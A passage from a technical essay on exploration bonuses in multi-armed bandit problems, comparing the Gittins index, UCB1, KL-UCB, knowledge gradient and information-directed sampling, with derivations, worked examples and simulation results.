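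*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) makes a similar comparison while holding the posterior variance fixed. It computes the Gittins bonus from the retirement problem at different noise levels and plots it beside the bonuses of UCB and a new rule called CAUSE. CAUSE is derived by treating choice as probabilistic inference. Its bonus follows the shape of the Gittins curve over two orders of magnitude of noise, while UCB's bonus does not change with noise. The paper rescales the curves to a common range, so they show how each bonus depends on noise but not whether its size is right.

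Russo leaves open whether a version of the theorem holds uniformly over all beliefs. For a narrow belief, the absolute gap between the bonuses is small because both bonuses are small, but their ratio is harder to control. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, then $x$ stays constant. Measured in standard deviations, the Gittins bonus then stays fixed while the quantile bonus keeps growing.

### A fixed number of pulls

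The same ratio of future to past appears when rewards are undiscounted and the horizon is fixed. The finite-horizon Gittins index of an arm is the largest fixed amount that could be deducted from the reward of each pull with the arm still worth playing, when the chooser can pull it at most $H$ more times and stop at any point.

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, bounds this index for normal arms with unit noise. Write the bonus as $s\sqrt{2\ln\beta}$. Then for some constant $k > 0$,

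$$k\,\min\left\{\frac{H}{(\ln H)^{3/2}},\; \frac{Hs^2}{(\ln Hs^2)^{1/2}}\right\} \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; \frac{H}{(\ln H)^{3/2}},$$

where any logarithm below 1 counts as 1. For a fixed belief and a long horizon, the bonus approaches $s\sqrt{2\ln H}$, which matches Russo's result with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. After many pulls the other term in the lower bound takes over, and $Hs^2$ is then about $H/n$. Setting $k = 1/4$ makes the lower bound a good approximation to the index. For an arm with 100 past pulls and 1,000 to come, it gives a bonus of 0.10, compared with 0.37 for a UCB bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln 1000/100}$.

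A rule with such small bonuses might be expected to abandon the best arm too often. Lattimore proves that it does not, at least when the prior is flat. Its frequentist regret over $T$ pulls is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \Delta_a\right),$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm $a$. This is the same order as for UCB. The difficulty in the proof is that the Gittins bonus falls to zero near the end while UCB's keeps growing, so Lattimore has to show that the rule learns enough about a near-optimal arm in the first half. With other normal priors the regret is still logarithmic in the long run, but a bad prior may do considerable harm before then.

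In simulations over 1,000 and 10,000 pulls, the flat-prior Gittins rule had much lower worst-case regret than UCB or Thompson sampling. It is still not exactly optimal, even for a Bayesian, because the index theorem requires geometric discounting. In Lattimore's counterexample, two pulls remain and the beliefs about the two arms are N(0, 1) and N($m_2$, 0.5). If $m_2 = 0.10$, the indices are 0.195 and 0.213, so the rule starts with the second arm. Starting with the first arm lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.10 but raises that of the last from 0.218 to 0.335, so the expected total is higher.

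Such mistakes seem to matter little. With two arms and a horizon of 2,000, Lattimore found the Gittins rule and the Bayesian optimum almost indistinguishable, and Kaufmann found that their Bayesian regret was very close for two yes/no arms over horizons up to 70. Lattimore also proves that, for two arms, the Bayesian optimum satisfies the same frequentist regret bounds, by showing that it never pulls an arm whose UCB-like score is below the other arm's Gittins index.

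### Dividing by the number of past pulls

Kaufmann uses approximations to the finite-horizon index to improve a frequentist rule. KL-UCB scores an arm by the largest mean $q$ that is still plausible given its data, in the sense that

$$n\,d(\bar x, q) \le \ln\!\big(t\,(\ln t)^c\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the arm's average after $n$ pulls and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between reward distributions with means $\bar x$ and $q$. Bounds that Burnetas and Katehakis published in 1997 imply that, when many pulls remain, the finite-horizon Gittins index has almost the same form. With $H$ pulls left, the right-hand side becomes $\ln(H/n)$.

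For normal rewards with unit noise, $d(\bar x, q) = (q - \bar x)^2/2$, so the Gittins index's bonus is about $\sqrt{2\ln(H/n)/n}$. With $H = 10{,}000$ pulls left, the bonus is 0.30 for an arm with 100 past pulls and 0.017 for one with 5,000. Replacing $\ln(H/n)$ with $\ln H$ gives 0.43 and 0.061. Dividing by $n$ inside the logarithm therefore reduces the bonus by about 30% for the less familiar arm and by nearly three quarters for the more familiar one.

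Two variants of KL-UCB make this change. KL-UCB⁺ uses $\ln(t(\ln t)^c/n)$, and KL-UCB-H⁺ replaces $t$ with the total horizon $T$. Others had already noticed that dividing by $n$ improves results in practice, and the Gittins approximation gives a reason. The variants match the Gittins index only partly, because neither uses the number of pulls that remain. Under KL-UCB⁺, an arm's score still rises while the chooser pulls other arms, even just before the end.

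Kaufmann proves that both variants are asymptotically optimal in Lai and Robbins's sense for $c \ge 7$, meaning that each worse arm receives the smallest possible number of pulls, to leading order in $\ln T$. The same holds for a slightly modified Bayes-UCB under any prior whose density is positive everywhere. The proof shows that the posterior quantile lies between two KL-UCB-type scores, so the choice of prior does not affect the asymptotic result. The constant $c$ matters more at practical horizons. At $t = 1{,}000$ with normal beliefs, Bayes-UCB's bonus is 3.1 standard deviations with $c = 0$ and 6.0 with $c = 7$.

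These frequentist guarantees do not distinguish the rules, but Bayesian regret does. Lai proved in 1987 that the lowest achievable Bayesian regret grows like $(\ln T)^2$. For $K$ yes/no arms with uniform priors, the leading term is

$$\frac{K-1}{K+1}\,(\ln T)^2.$$

Kaufmann simulated problems with 5 to 20 such arms over 20,000 pulls. The regret of KL-UCB⁺, KL-UCB-H⁺ and Thompson sampling grew at close to this rate, while that of KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB grew faster. KL-UCB⁺ and KL-UCB-H⁺ came closer to the Bayesian optimum than Bayes-UCB because they explore less among arms they have already pulled often, even though they are built from frequentist intervals and Bayes-UCB uses a prior and a posterior.

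Better approximations to the Gittins index can also outperform posterior quantiles. *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation* (Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma, 2023) estimates the discounted index by simulating an arm's future rewards, and the simulations also give a confidence interval for the index. On a bandit with random effects, the resulting rule significantly outperformed both Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling.

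## What frequentist confidence bonuses measure

A posterior quantile is at least computed from a belief about the arm, whereas UCB1 uses only the arm's average reward and two counts. UCB1's bonus is in units of reward, but its size comes from a limit on how often the score may fall below the arm's true mean.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to UCB1

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an arm has mean $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average $\bar x$ of $n$ rewards is too low by $\varepsilon$ or more:

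$$P(\bar x \le \mu - \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen error probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The average plus this $\varepsilon$ is an upper confidence bound, which the true mean exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. Auer and colleagues set $\delta = t^{-4}$, so the error probability shrinks with time. Then $\ln(1/\delta) = 4\ln t$, and $\varepsilon$ becomes $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, the UCB1 bonus.

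The exponent 4 is there to make the regret proof work. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best mean and the mean of some worse arm. Once the chooser has pulled the worse arm $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, its bonus is at most $\Delta/2$. It can then have the top score only if its average is at least one bonus too high, or the best arm's average is at least one bonus too low. At time $t$ each of the two arms may have had any number of pulls up to $t$, which makes at most $t^2$ combinations, and each combination contributes an error probability of at most $2t^{-4}$. The total is $2t^{-2}$ at time $t$, and over all times these sum to $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is therefore at most

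$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Faber (2026), in *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL*, has since verified UCB's probabilistic guarantees and regret bounds with software that checks every proof step.

The derivation uses the range of the rewards, the arm's pull count and the total pull count. It has no prior and doesn't account for what the chooser could gain from a better estimate. If the best alternative's average rises from 0.45 to 0.95, the bonus of every other arm stays the same. The bonus scales with the range of the rewards, so it is 100 times as large for rewards between 0 and 100 as for rewards between 0 and 1. It is in units of reward because the width of an interval for a mean has the same units as the mean, and this doesn't necessarily make it the value of anything.

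Auer and colleagues also tried a smaller bonus, $\sqrt{(\ln t/n)\min(1/4, V)}$, where $V$ is an upper confidence bound on the variance of the arm's rewards. This is at most about 35% of the UCB1 bonus. They could not prove a regret bound for it, but it did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, which means that much of UCB1's bonus is there for the proof.

### Why the logarithm keeps growing

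A confidence bound with a fixed error probability would be simpler, but its bonus would not rise while an arm goes unpulled, so a chooser using it can stop pulling the best arm permanently, as in the earlier example of interval estimation. Auer and Ortner describe the risk in exploiting the apparent best arm as the chance that the true best arm "is currently underestimated".

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the chooser's own behaviour preserves them. An overestimated arm attracts pulls that correct the estimate, while an underestimated arm gets few pulls or none. Psychologists call the resulting pessimism the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if the learner samples a bad-looking option less often rather than avoiding it entirely. UCB1 samples this way, so we should expect its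 averages for neglected arms to be somewhat too low, but the growing bonus still brings the chooser back to those arms.

Lai and Robbins worked out how often a chooser must go back. They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every bandit in a given family, such as all yes/no bandits. For any such rule, every worse arm $a$ satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{d(\mu_a,\mu^*)},$$

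where $N_a(T)$ is the number of pulls of the arm in the first $T$ periods and $d$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let arm A succeed 60% of the time and arm B 50%, and suppose a rule gives up on B after $n$ pulls. Now imagine a different bandit in which B's true rate is $q$, slightly above 0.6. Results that look like those of a 50% arm still turn up there by bad luck, with probability of about $e^{-n\,d(0.5,q)}$. The rule then gives up on what is now the best arm and loses $q - 0.6$ on nearly all $T$ pulls. Its expected regret on the imagined bandit is about

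$$(q-0.6)\,T\,e^{-n\,d(0.5,q)}.$$

This stays below every power of $T$ only if $n$ is at least about $\ln T/d(0.5,q)$. As $q$ approaches 0.6, the divergence $d(0.5,q)$ approaches 0.0204, and the minimum number of pulls of the worse arm approaches about 451 for $T = 10{,}000$ and 677 for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$.

The bad luck has to become rarer as $T$ grows because each mistake wastes more pulls. The $\ln t$ in a confidence bonus serves the same purpose. A neglected arm's bonus rises because the rule now requires a smaller probability of having misjudged the arm, not because the chooser has learned anything new about it.

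UCB1's pulls of a worse arm grow at the optimal logarithmic rate, but with too large a constant. The proven upper bound is $8/\Delta^2$ pulls per unit of $\ln T$, while the minimum is $1/d$. Auer and colleagues note that $d$ is at least $2\Delta^2$, so their bound is at least 16 times the minimum. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and 10,000 pulls, the bound is 823 pulls of the worse arm, and the Lai–Robbins formula gives 30. Some of that gap exists because the proof overestimates how often UCB1 pulls the worse arm. If every average exactly equaled its true mean, UCB1 would pull that arm about 156 times.

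### UCB1 and the three tests

The first test for reading a bonus as the value of information was whether it comes from the value function of a real decision problem. UCB1's bonus fails this test. With one past pull at $t = 100$, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln 100} = 3.03$, so the score is at least 3.03 even if that pull yielded nothing, although the arm can never give more than 1. If the score were an indifference point, like the Gittins index, the chooser would turn down a guaranteed reward of 2 per period to keep pulling the arm. An arm with an average reward of 0.5 must get 37 of the first 100 pulls before its score falls to 1.

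The exact null-action score can't be that large either, because it never exceeds the whole problem's value per period, which is at most 1 when rewards are at most 1. The gain from learning now rather than never can exceed 1, but unlike the UCB1 bonus, it depends on the alternative and on how many pulls are left.

The second test is whether the decision problem behind the bonus stays the same as time passes. An arm that is pulled ten times and then left alone has a bonus of 0.96 at $t = 100$, 1.36 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 1.66 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Under a fixed discount factor, the value of pulling it would not change, because the chooser's knowledge of the arm has not changed. Under a fixed horizon with the same knowledge of all the arms, the value could only fall, whereas the bonus rises.

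This can lose reward on the last pull. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 pulls, and after 999 of them one arm has averaged 0.6 over 959 pulls and the other 0.2 over 40. UCB1 scores them at 0.72 and 0.79, so it chooses the second arm. This gives up about 0.4 of expected reward for an observation that comes too late to guide any choice.

UCB1 does not require a known horizon, and its guarantee holds at every time $t$. A chooser who doesn't know when the pulls will end can't safely let the bonus shrink. This is a fair defense of the bonus as protection for an indefinite future, but the bonus on that last pull is still worth nothing.

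The third test is that the bonus should vanish when no observation could change a choice. Suppose the chooser knows that one of two arms always gives a reward of 1, the maximum possible. No observation of the other arm could make it the better choice, but UCB1 keeps pulling it because the formula doesn't account for what the chooser knows about the first arm. If the second arm's average reward is 0.5, UCB1 pulls it about 62 times in the first 10,000 pulls.

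The UCB1 bonus measures how far the arm's mean could lie above its observed average, at an error rate that falls as $t$ grows. As with any index rule, one can recover a function whose expected change equals this bonus, but that function is not the value of what the chooser knows.

### What KL-UCB and horizon-aware bounds repair

KL-UCB uses the same logic with a sharper inequality. For yes/no arms and many other standard families, the probability that an average of $n$ rewards lies at or below some level $x < \mu$ is at most $e^{-n\,d(x,\mu)}$. Kaufmann's resulting guarantee is that if the constant $c$ in the rule's threshold, $\ln(t(\ln t)^c)$, is at least 3, the score exceeds the true mean with probability at least roughly $1 - 1/(t(\ln t)^{c-2})$. Because the divergence between two yes/no arms is at least twice the squared difference of their means, the bound is never looser than Hoeffding's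 at the same confidence level. It is much tighter for means near 0 or 1, where yes/no rewards vary little.

The scores below are for $t = 100$ and $c = 0$. A larger $c$, which the proofs require, would raise the KL-UCB scores.

| Successes / pulls | UCB1 score | KL-UCB score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 3.03 | 0.99 |
| 0 / 10 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 5 / 10 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| 25 / 50 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

No KL-UCB score for a yes/no arm exceeds 1, so KL-UCB avoids impossible scores. It also reaches the Lai–Robbins constant. For the arms with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the same calculation gives about 26 pulls of the worse arm for KL-UCB with $c = 0$, compared with 156 for UCB1.

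When one arm always pays 1, KL-UCB permanently abandons the other arm after a single failure, because that failure shows the arm's mean is below 1 and keeps its score below 1 forever. This is a special case. If the chooser has a coin it knows to be fair and an arm that always pays 0.6, the coin's bonus stays positive and KL-UCB keeps tossing it, about $\ln T/0.0204$ times in the long run. Sharper inequalities don't help, because any rule that meets Lai and Robbins's condition must treat the coin as an arm of unknown mean. It must do so because on some other bandit in the family, an arm with the same results is the best one.

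Knowing the horizon fixes other faults. The next table tracks a normal arm with unit noise that has been pulled 100 times, while the chooser pulls other arms. The problem has 10,000 pulls in total. The last column uses the number of pulls left instead of the total horizon, as the approximation to the finite-horizon Gittins index does.

| Pulls so far | KL-UCB bonus | KL-UCB-H⁺ bonus | Bonus from pulls left |
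|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 9,000 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 9,900 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0 |

(Again, $c = 0$.) The KL-UCB-H⁺ bonus does not rise, because it uses the total horizon from the start, but it still rewards exploration on the last pull. Only the bonus in the last column falls as the chance to use the information runs out. The formula for that column approximates a Bayesian index, although computing it does not require a prior.

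### Stopping for good on the worse arm

A bonus equal to the value of information can lead the chooser to permanently abandon the best arm.

Gittins's 1979 paper has a small example of this in its table of indices for $\gamma = 0.75$. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reproduces part of the table. The two counts in the table are the parameters of the Beta belief, which both start at one under the uniform prior, although the entry describes them as wins and losses. Suppose a known arm pays 0.45 every time and the chooser starts with a uniform belief about another arm.

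| Belief | Results so far | Gittins index | Choice beside 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | none | 0.621 | pull |
| Beta(1,2) | one failure | 0.426 | drop |
| Beta(2,2) | one success, one failure | 0.576 | pull |
| Beta(2,3) | one success, two failures | 0.464 | pull |

The chooser tries the uncertain arm and, if the first pull fails, never pulls it again. Its index falls to 0.426, below the known arm's 0.45, and stays there because pulling the known arm gives no information about the uncertain one. If the uncertain arm's true success rate is 0.9, this happens with probability 0.1, and the chooser then earns, on average, half of what they could have earned on every later pull. Nearly all the risk is in the first result, because after one success even two failures in a row leave the index above 0.45.

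The chooser can do this without being overconfident. Starting from a uniform prior, it still assigns a 30% probability after one failure that the arm is better than 0.45. But another try lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.117, and with $\gamma = 0.75$ the weights of all later pulls sum to only 3. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the index after one failure is 0.500, which is above 0.45, so the chooser tries again and gives up only after a second failure. The 0.9 arm fails twice in a row with probability 0.01.

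Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found that a shop can settle on the less profitable price. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the question to a broad class of discounted control problems, where the optimal decision-maker's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, studied incomplete learning under the Gittins rule. Sobel (2000), in *Economists' Models of Learning*, explains that with two yes/no arms and independent, continuous priors, an optimal discounting chooser switches arms only finitely many times and sometimes ends on the inferior one. Sobel contrasts this with statistical models in which data arrive whatever the decision-maker does, so learning is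 complete. In a bandit problem, gathering data can mean giving up reward, and at some point another observation is not worth the reward given up.

Discounting, more than the use of a prior, makes it optimal to stop exploring for good. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, Francetich and Kreps (2019) show for a related problem that the optimal value per period approaches what a clairvoyant would earn as the discount factor approaches 1. But they point out that for any fixed discount factor, the optimal strategy has infinite expected regret in the long run, because there is a positive probability of a mistake that lasts forever.

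### What each side buys

In the example, the 0.9 arm also fails on its first pull one time in ten under UCB1, but after trying each arm once, UCB1 returns to that arm on the fifth pull. Its regret bound for this problem is about 166 over 10,000 undiscounted pulls. The chooser who follows the Gittins rule for $\gamma = 0.75$ expects to lose about 450 over the same number of pulls, because one time in ten they give up 0.45 on almost every pull.

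If the uncertain arm's true rate is 0.2 instead, giving up early works well. The Gittins rule drops the arm after the first pull with probability 0.8. UCB1 keeps pulling it, and if the averages match the true means, it does so about 214 times in 10,000, for a regret of about 54. The Gittins rule can stay below the Lai–Robbins minimum here because that minimum applies only to rules that do well on every bandit, and the Gittins rule does not.

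Counting regret over 10,000 undiscounted pulls in itself favours the frequentist. For someone with a discount factor of 0.75, everything after the twentieth pull carries 0.3% of the total weight. Abandoning the 0.9 arm after one failure then loses 1.35 in discounted reward and has a probability of 0.1. Francetich and Kreps object that the undiscounted criterion favours rules that are certain to learn the truth, and takes account of the reward lost in learning it only after that.

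They tested the point by simulation on a harder problem, in which the chooser picks a set of tools each period, as a manager might pick a team from a pool of candidates. Different sets can share members, so the index theorem does not apply. The six heuristics based on Bayes' rule included Thompson sampling and a Bayesian relative of UCB, which ignores any hypothesis whose posterior probability is below a fixed threshold and acts on the most favourable of the rest. Both do well for very patient choosers, but with discounting they can fall short of heuristics that give more weight to the short-run reward lost by exploring. This is evidence against using such rules in discounted problems, though it is weak evidence of how UCB1 in particular would do.

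The frequentist guarantee also doesn't depend on a correct prior. Auer and colleagues' proof doesn't even require independent rewards, as long as each arm's expected reward stays the same whatever its past rewards were. The Bayesian rule gets the highest average reward under its prior, but it can do poorly if that prior is wrong. For example, if most untested arms succeed 90% of the time, a chooser with the uniform prior above would still abandon one in ten of them after a single failed pull.

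### Beliefs that the algorithm makes up

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, try to get the guarantee while still using Bayes' rule. In their view, frequentist methods need a new analysis for each kind of problem, while a posterior is a general tool but requires a prior that the chooser may not have. Their algorithms construct a new belief, which they call an algorithmic belief, in every round.

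In the version closest to Thompson sampling, the chooser gives each arm $a$ a probability $q(a)$, equal for all arms at first, and draws the next arm to pull from $q$.

1. Before the pull, the algorithm looks for a joint belief $\nu$ about the arms' rewards and about which arm is best. It picks the $\nu$ that maximizes

$$\text{expected regret} \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,(\text{information gain}) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu^*, q).$$

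2. The chooser pulls an arm and sees the reward.
3. Bayes' rule, with $\nu$ as the prior, gives a posterior probability that each arm is best. These probabilities become the new $q$, and the algorithm discards the rest of $\nu$.

Here $\nu^*$ is the part of $\nu$ about which arm is best, the information gain is how much the next reward is expected to reveal about which arm is best, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The chosen belief therefore describes an unfavorable but plausible situation in which the chooser's present plan yields little reward and little information.

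Xu and Zeevi prove that the sum of these maximized quantities, plus $(\ln K)/\eta$, bounds the frequentist regret. For $K$ arms with mean rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, the regret over $T$ pulls is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,(4K+4)\,T\ln K}.$$

With ten arms and 10,000 pulls, this bound is about 1,420. It grows much faster than a logarithm, but it does not depend on the gaps between the arms. It also holds even if an adversary sets the rewards, with regret measured against the best single arm in hindsight. In their experiments on ordinary yes/no bandits, a simplified version outperformed UCB and was comparable to Thompson sampling.

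Although every step uses a posterior, the method gives no exploration bonus that can be read as the value of information. Its learning term measures information in nats, and the constant $\eta$ that converts it into reward comes from the number of arms and the horizon. The beliefs also don't carry over between rounds as a Bayesian's would. Before a pull, the expected posterior equals the belief the algorithm has just constructed, which may differ from the $q$ produced by the previous round. The probability that an arm is best is then no longer a martingale. The argument that information never has negative expected value requires a martingale, so it doesn't apply here.

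## Arms that inform about one another or change unobserved

In the classic problem, pulling an arm changes only the belief about that arm, so an index rule can score each arm from its own data. When one arm's results are also evidence about other arms, a pull may be valuable only for what it reveals about the others.

Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 on every pull, the other nine give nothing, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the rewarding one. An eleventh arm always gives 0, but pulling it reveals which arm gives the reward. A player who pulls the eleventh arm first goes one period without a reward. A player who tries the ten arms in turn goes between zero and nine periods without one, or 4.5 on average.

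With $\gamma = 0.9$, starting with the eleventh arm is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while searching is worth 6.5. The eleventh arm's exact bonus is therefore 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9, and each ordinary arm scores 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. The eleventh arm's bonus could not be calculated from its own data, because its mean is known to be 0 and so its Gittins index is also 0. The bonus also depends on how much the chooser already knows about the other arms. When only two candidates are left, it falls to 0.45, and trying one of them is better because that reveals the answer just as well and may also pay.

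A confidence-bound rule never selects the eleventh arm, because the arm's upper limit is 0. Thompson sampling never selects it either, because the arm has no chance of being the best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a version in which the revealing arm's reward identifies the good arm: if arm number $\theta$ is the good one, the reward is $1/(2\theta)$. The regret of both rules then grows in proportion to the number of arms, while the regret of a chooser who pulls the revealing arm first doesn't depend on that number.

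### A poor arm that separates two good ones

That example is contrived, but the same thing happens in linear bandits, a standard model for related arms. Each arm has a known list of features $x_a$, and its expected reward is $x_a^\top\theta$, where the unknown weights $\theta$ are the same for every arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) prove in *The End of Optimism?* that the long-run regret of confidence-bound methods and Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable here.

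Their counterexample has three arms and two features. With particular numbers, and noise variance 1, it looks like this:

| Arm | Features | Mean if $\theta = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

Pulling A many times reveals the first weight, but not whether the second weight exceeds ½, which would make C better than A. Pulling B measures the second weight directly, while C's reward includes only 0.02 times that weight, so one pull of B is as informative about it as 2,500 pulls of C.

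To have low regret on every problem of this kind, a chooser with $T$ pulls must rule out a second weight above ½ with an error probability of about $1/T$. This takes about $8\ln T$ pulls of B, each of which loses 1. With C, it takes $20{,}000\ln T$ pulls that each lose 0.01, for a total loss of $200\ln T$.

A confidence-bound rule pulls B at first but stops once B's upper limit falls below 1, after about $2\ln T$ pulls. The second weight could still be above ½ then, so the remaining information has to come from pulling C, and the rule's regret is about $152\ln T$. Over ten million pulls that is about 2,450, compared with 129 for a chooser who keeps using B. The ratio of the two regrets grows without limit as C moves closer to A.

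Lattimore and Szepesvári's general lower bound is an optimization problem. The regret of any consistently good rule grows at least as fast as $\ln T$ times

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \sum_a \alpha_a \Delta_a \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_a^\top H^{-1} x_a \le \frac{\Delta_a^2}{2}\ \text{ for every worse arm } a, \qquad H = \sum_a \alpha_a x_a x_a^\top,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the arm's gap and $\alpha_a \ln T$ is the number of times the chooser pulls it. The constraint requires enough data to establish every gap, and the objective asks for the cheapest way to get it. Their own strategy reaches this bound. It estimates the gaps from a few initial pulls, solves the problem for those estimates, follows the solution, and falls back on an ordinary confidence bound if later data contradict the estimates. Lattimore and Szepesvári call it "extraordinarily naive" and don't expect it to do well over short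 horizons.

The horizon matters a lot here, because pulling C 10,000 times in a row loses only 100, and the $8\ln T$ formula already gives 74 at that horizon. But the weakness does show up in simulations. On three-arm problems of this type, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports that its rules, which compare an arm's squared estimated gap with its squared confidence width, have much lower regret than a linear confidence bound or linear Thompson sampling.

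### The knowledge gradient with correlated beliefs

The knowledge gradient can include the value of what an arm reveals about others, because it is defined by the best posterior mean over all arms. For the eleventh arm above, one pull raises the best mean from 0.1 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives a bonus of 8.1, so the rule selects that arm first.

With normal beliefs the calculation is short. Let the arm means have estimates $m_j$ and covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$, and let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$. One pull of arm $a$ then moves every estimate in proportion to a single standard normal variable $Z$, so

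$$\nu_a = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\Big(m_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ja}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\Sigma_{aa}}}\,Z\Big)\Big] - \max_j m_j.$$

For two arms whose means each have belief N(0, 1), with noise variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ between the means, the formula reduces to $0.282\,(1-\rho)$. The knowledge gradient is 0.282 if the arms are independent, 0.028 if $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.536 if $\rho = -0.9$. The belief about the pulled arm and the information gain of half a bit are the same in all three cases. But with a strong positive correlation, a good result raises both estimates and rarely helps the chooser decide between the arms.

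In *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems*, Ryzhov and co-authors report that the rule outperforms many other learning policies when beliefs are correlated. But correlation also creates new ways for one-step lookahead to go wrong.

Russo and Van Roy construct a case where the chooser is looking for one prize among many items, say 64. On each pull, the chooser may test any set of $k$ items, which pays $1/k$ if the prize is among them and 0 otherwise, or take a sure ½. The fastest search tests half of the remaining items each time and finds the prize in six pulls. But the knowledge gradient of testing half the items is zero, because learning which half contains the prize doesn't immediately give the chooser anything better than the sure ½. With a long horizon, the knowledge-gradient rule instead tests items one by one and fails 31.5 times on average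 before finding the prize.

### Regret per bit

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, measures what a pull reveals in bits or nats instead of reward. Let $\Delta(a)$ now be the expected regret from pulling arm $a$ once, given present beliefs. Let $g(a)$ be the information gain from that pull about which arm is best. The rule pulls arms at random with the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that minimize

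$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g(a)}.$$

In the example with ten candidates, the naming arm has a regret of 1 and yields $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, for a ratio of 0.43. An ordinary arm has a regret of 0.9 and yields 0.33 nats, for a ratio of 2.5. The rule therefore pulls the naming arm. With only two or three candidates, it tries them directly. These choices exactly match the optimal plan at $\gamma = 0.9$, although the rule looks only one pull ahead.

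Counting bits avoids the knowledge gradient's blind spot. Several observations can be valuable together when each is worth nothing alone, but information gains simply add up. The total that the chooser can expect to learn about the best arm is at most the initial entropy $H$, which is at most $\ln K$ for $K$ arms. The regret in each period is the square root of the ratio times the information gained, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the Bayesian regret over $T$ pulls:

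$$\text{Regret} \le \sqrt{\bar\Psi\, H\, T},$$

where $\bar\Psi$ is the average ratio. If rewards vary by at most 1, the minimized ratio never exceeds $K/2$, or $d/2$ in a linear bandit with $d$ features. For ten equally promising arms and 10,000 pulls, the bound is 339 in general and 152 with two features. Thompson sampling has the same guarantees, so the bounds don't explain why information-directed sampling does better.

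The rule counts only information about the best arm because other information can be useless. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any number of products. Showing everything is always best, since the customer then picks their favourite. A shop following a rule that rewards information about the customer's full ranking would hide the favourite to learn which product comes second.

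### The bonus implied by the ratio

Although information-directed sampling minimizes a ratio, one can recover an exploration bonus from it. Let $\Delta^*$ and $g^*$ be the average regret and information gain under the chosen probabilities. Setting the derivative of $\Psi$ to zero shows that every arm the rule might pull has the highest value of

$$\bar\mu_a + \frac{\Delta^*}{2g^*}\,g(a).$$

The bonus is the information gain in nats multiplied by half the regret that the chooser currently incurs per nat.

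Suppose one arm has a known success rate of 0.5 and another has a rate of 0.75 with probability 0.2 and 0.25 otherwise. A single success raises the uncertain arm's expected rate from 0.35 to only 0.46, still below 0.5, so its knowledge gradient is zero and the knowledge-gradient rule never tries it. Information-directed sampling pulls it with probability one third. The randomness is essential, because choosing the known arm with certainty would yield no information and leave beliefs the same in the next period.

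The implied bonus of the uncertain arm is 0.15, which equals the difference between the two expected rewards. It doesn't depend on how many pulls are left. It also wouldn't change if the rewards were normal with the same two possible means, however noisy they were, because when only one arm is informative, its information gain cancels out of the formula. The Gittins bonus would depend on both the noise and the discount factor. So the implied bonus is in units of reward, but it isn't the value of the information to this chooser.

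It still works well in simulation. The next table gives the average regret that Russo and Van Roy found over 2,000 simulated problems of each type (500 for KG(*) in the last column). They used a faster variant of their rule that replaces information gain with the variance of an arm's expected reward across the possible identities of the best arm.

| Rule | 10 yes/no arms | 10 normal arms | 30 arms with 5 shared features |
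|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling (variance form) | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG(*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

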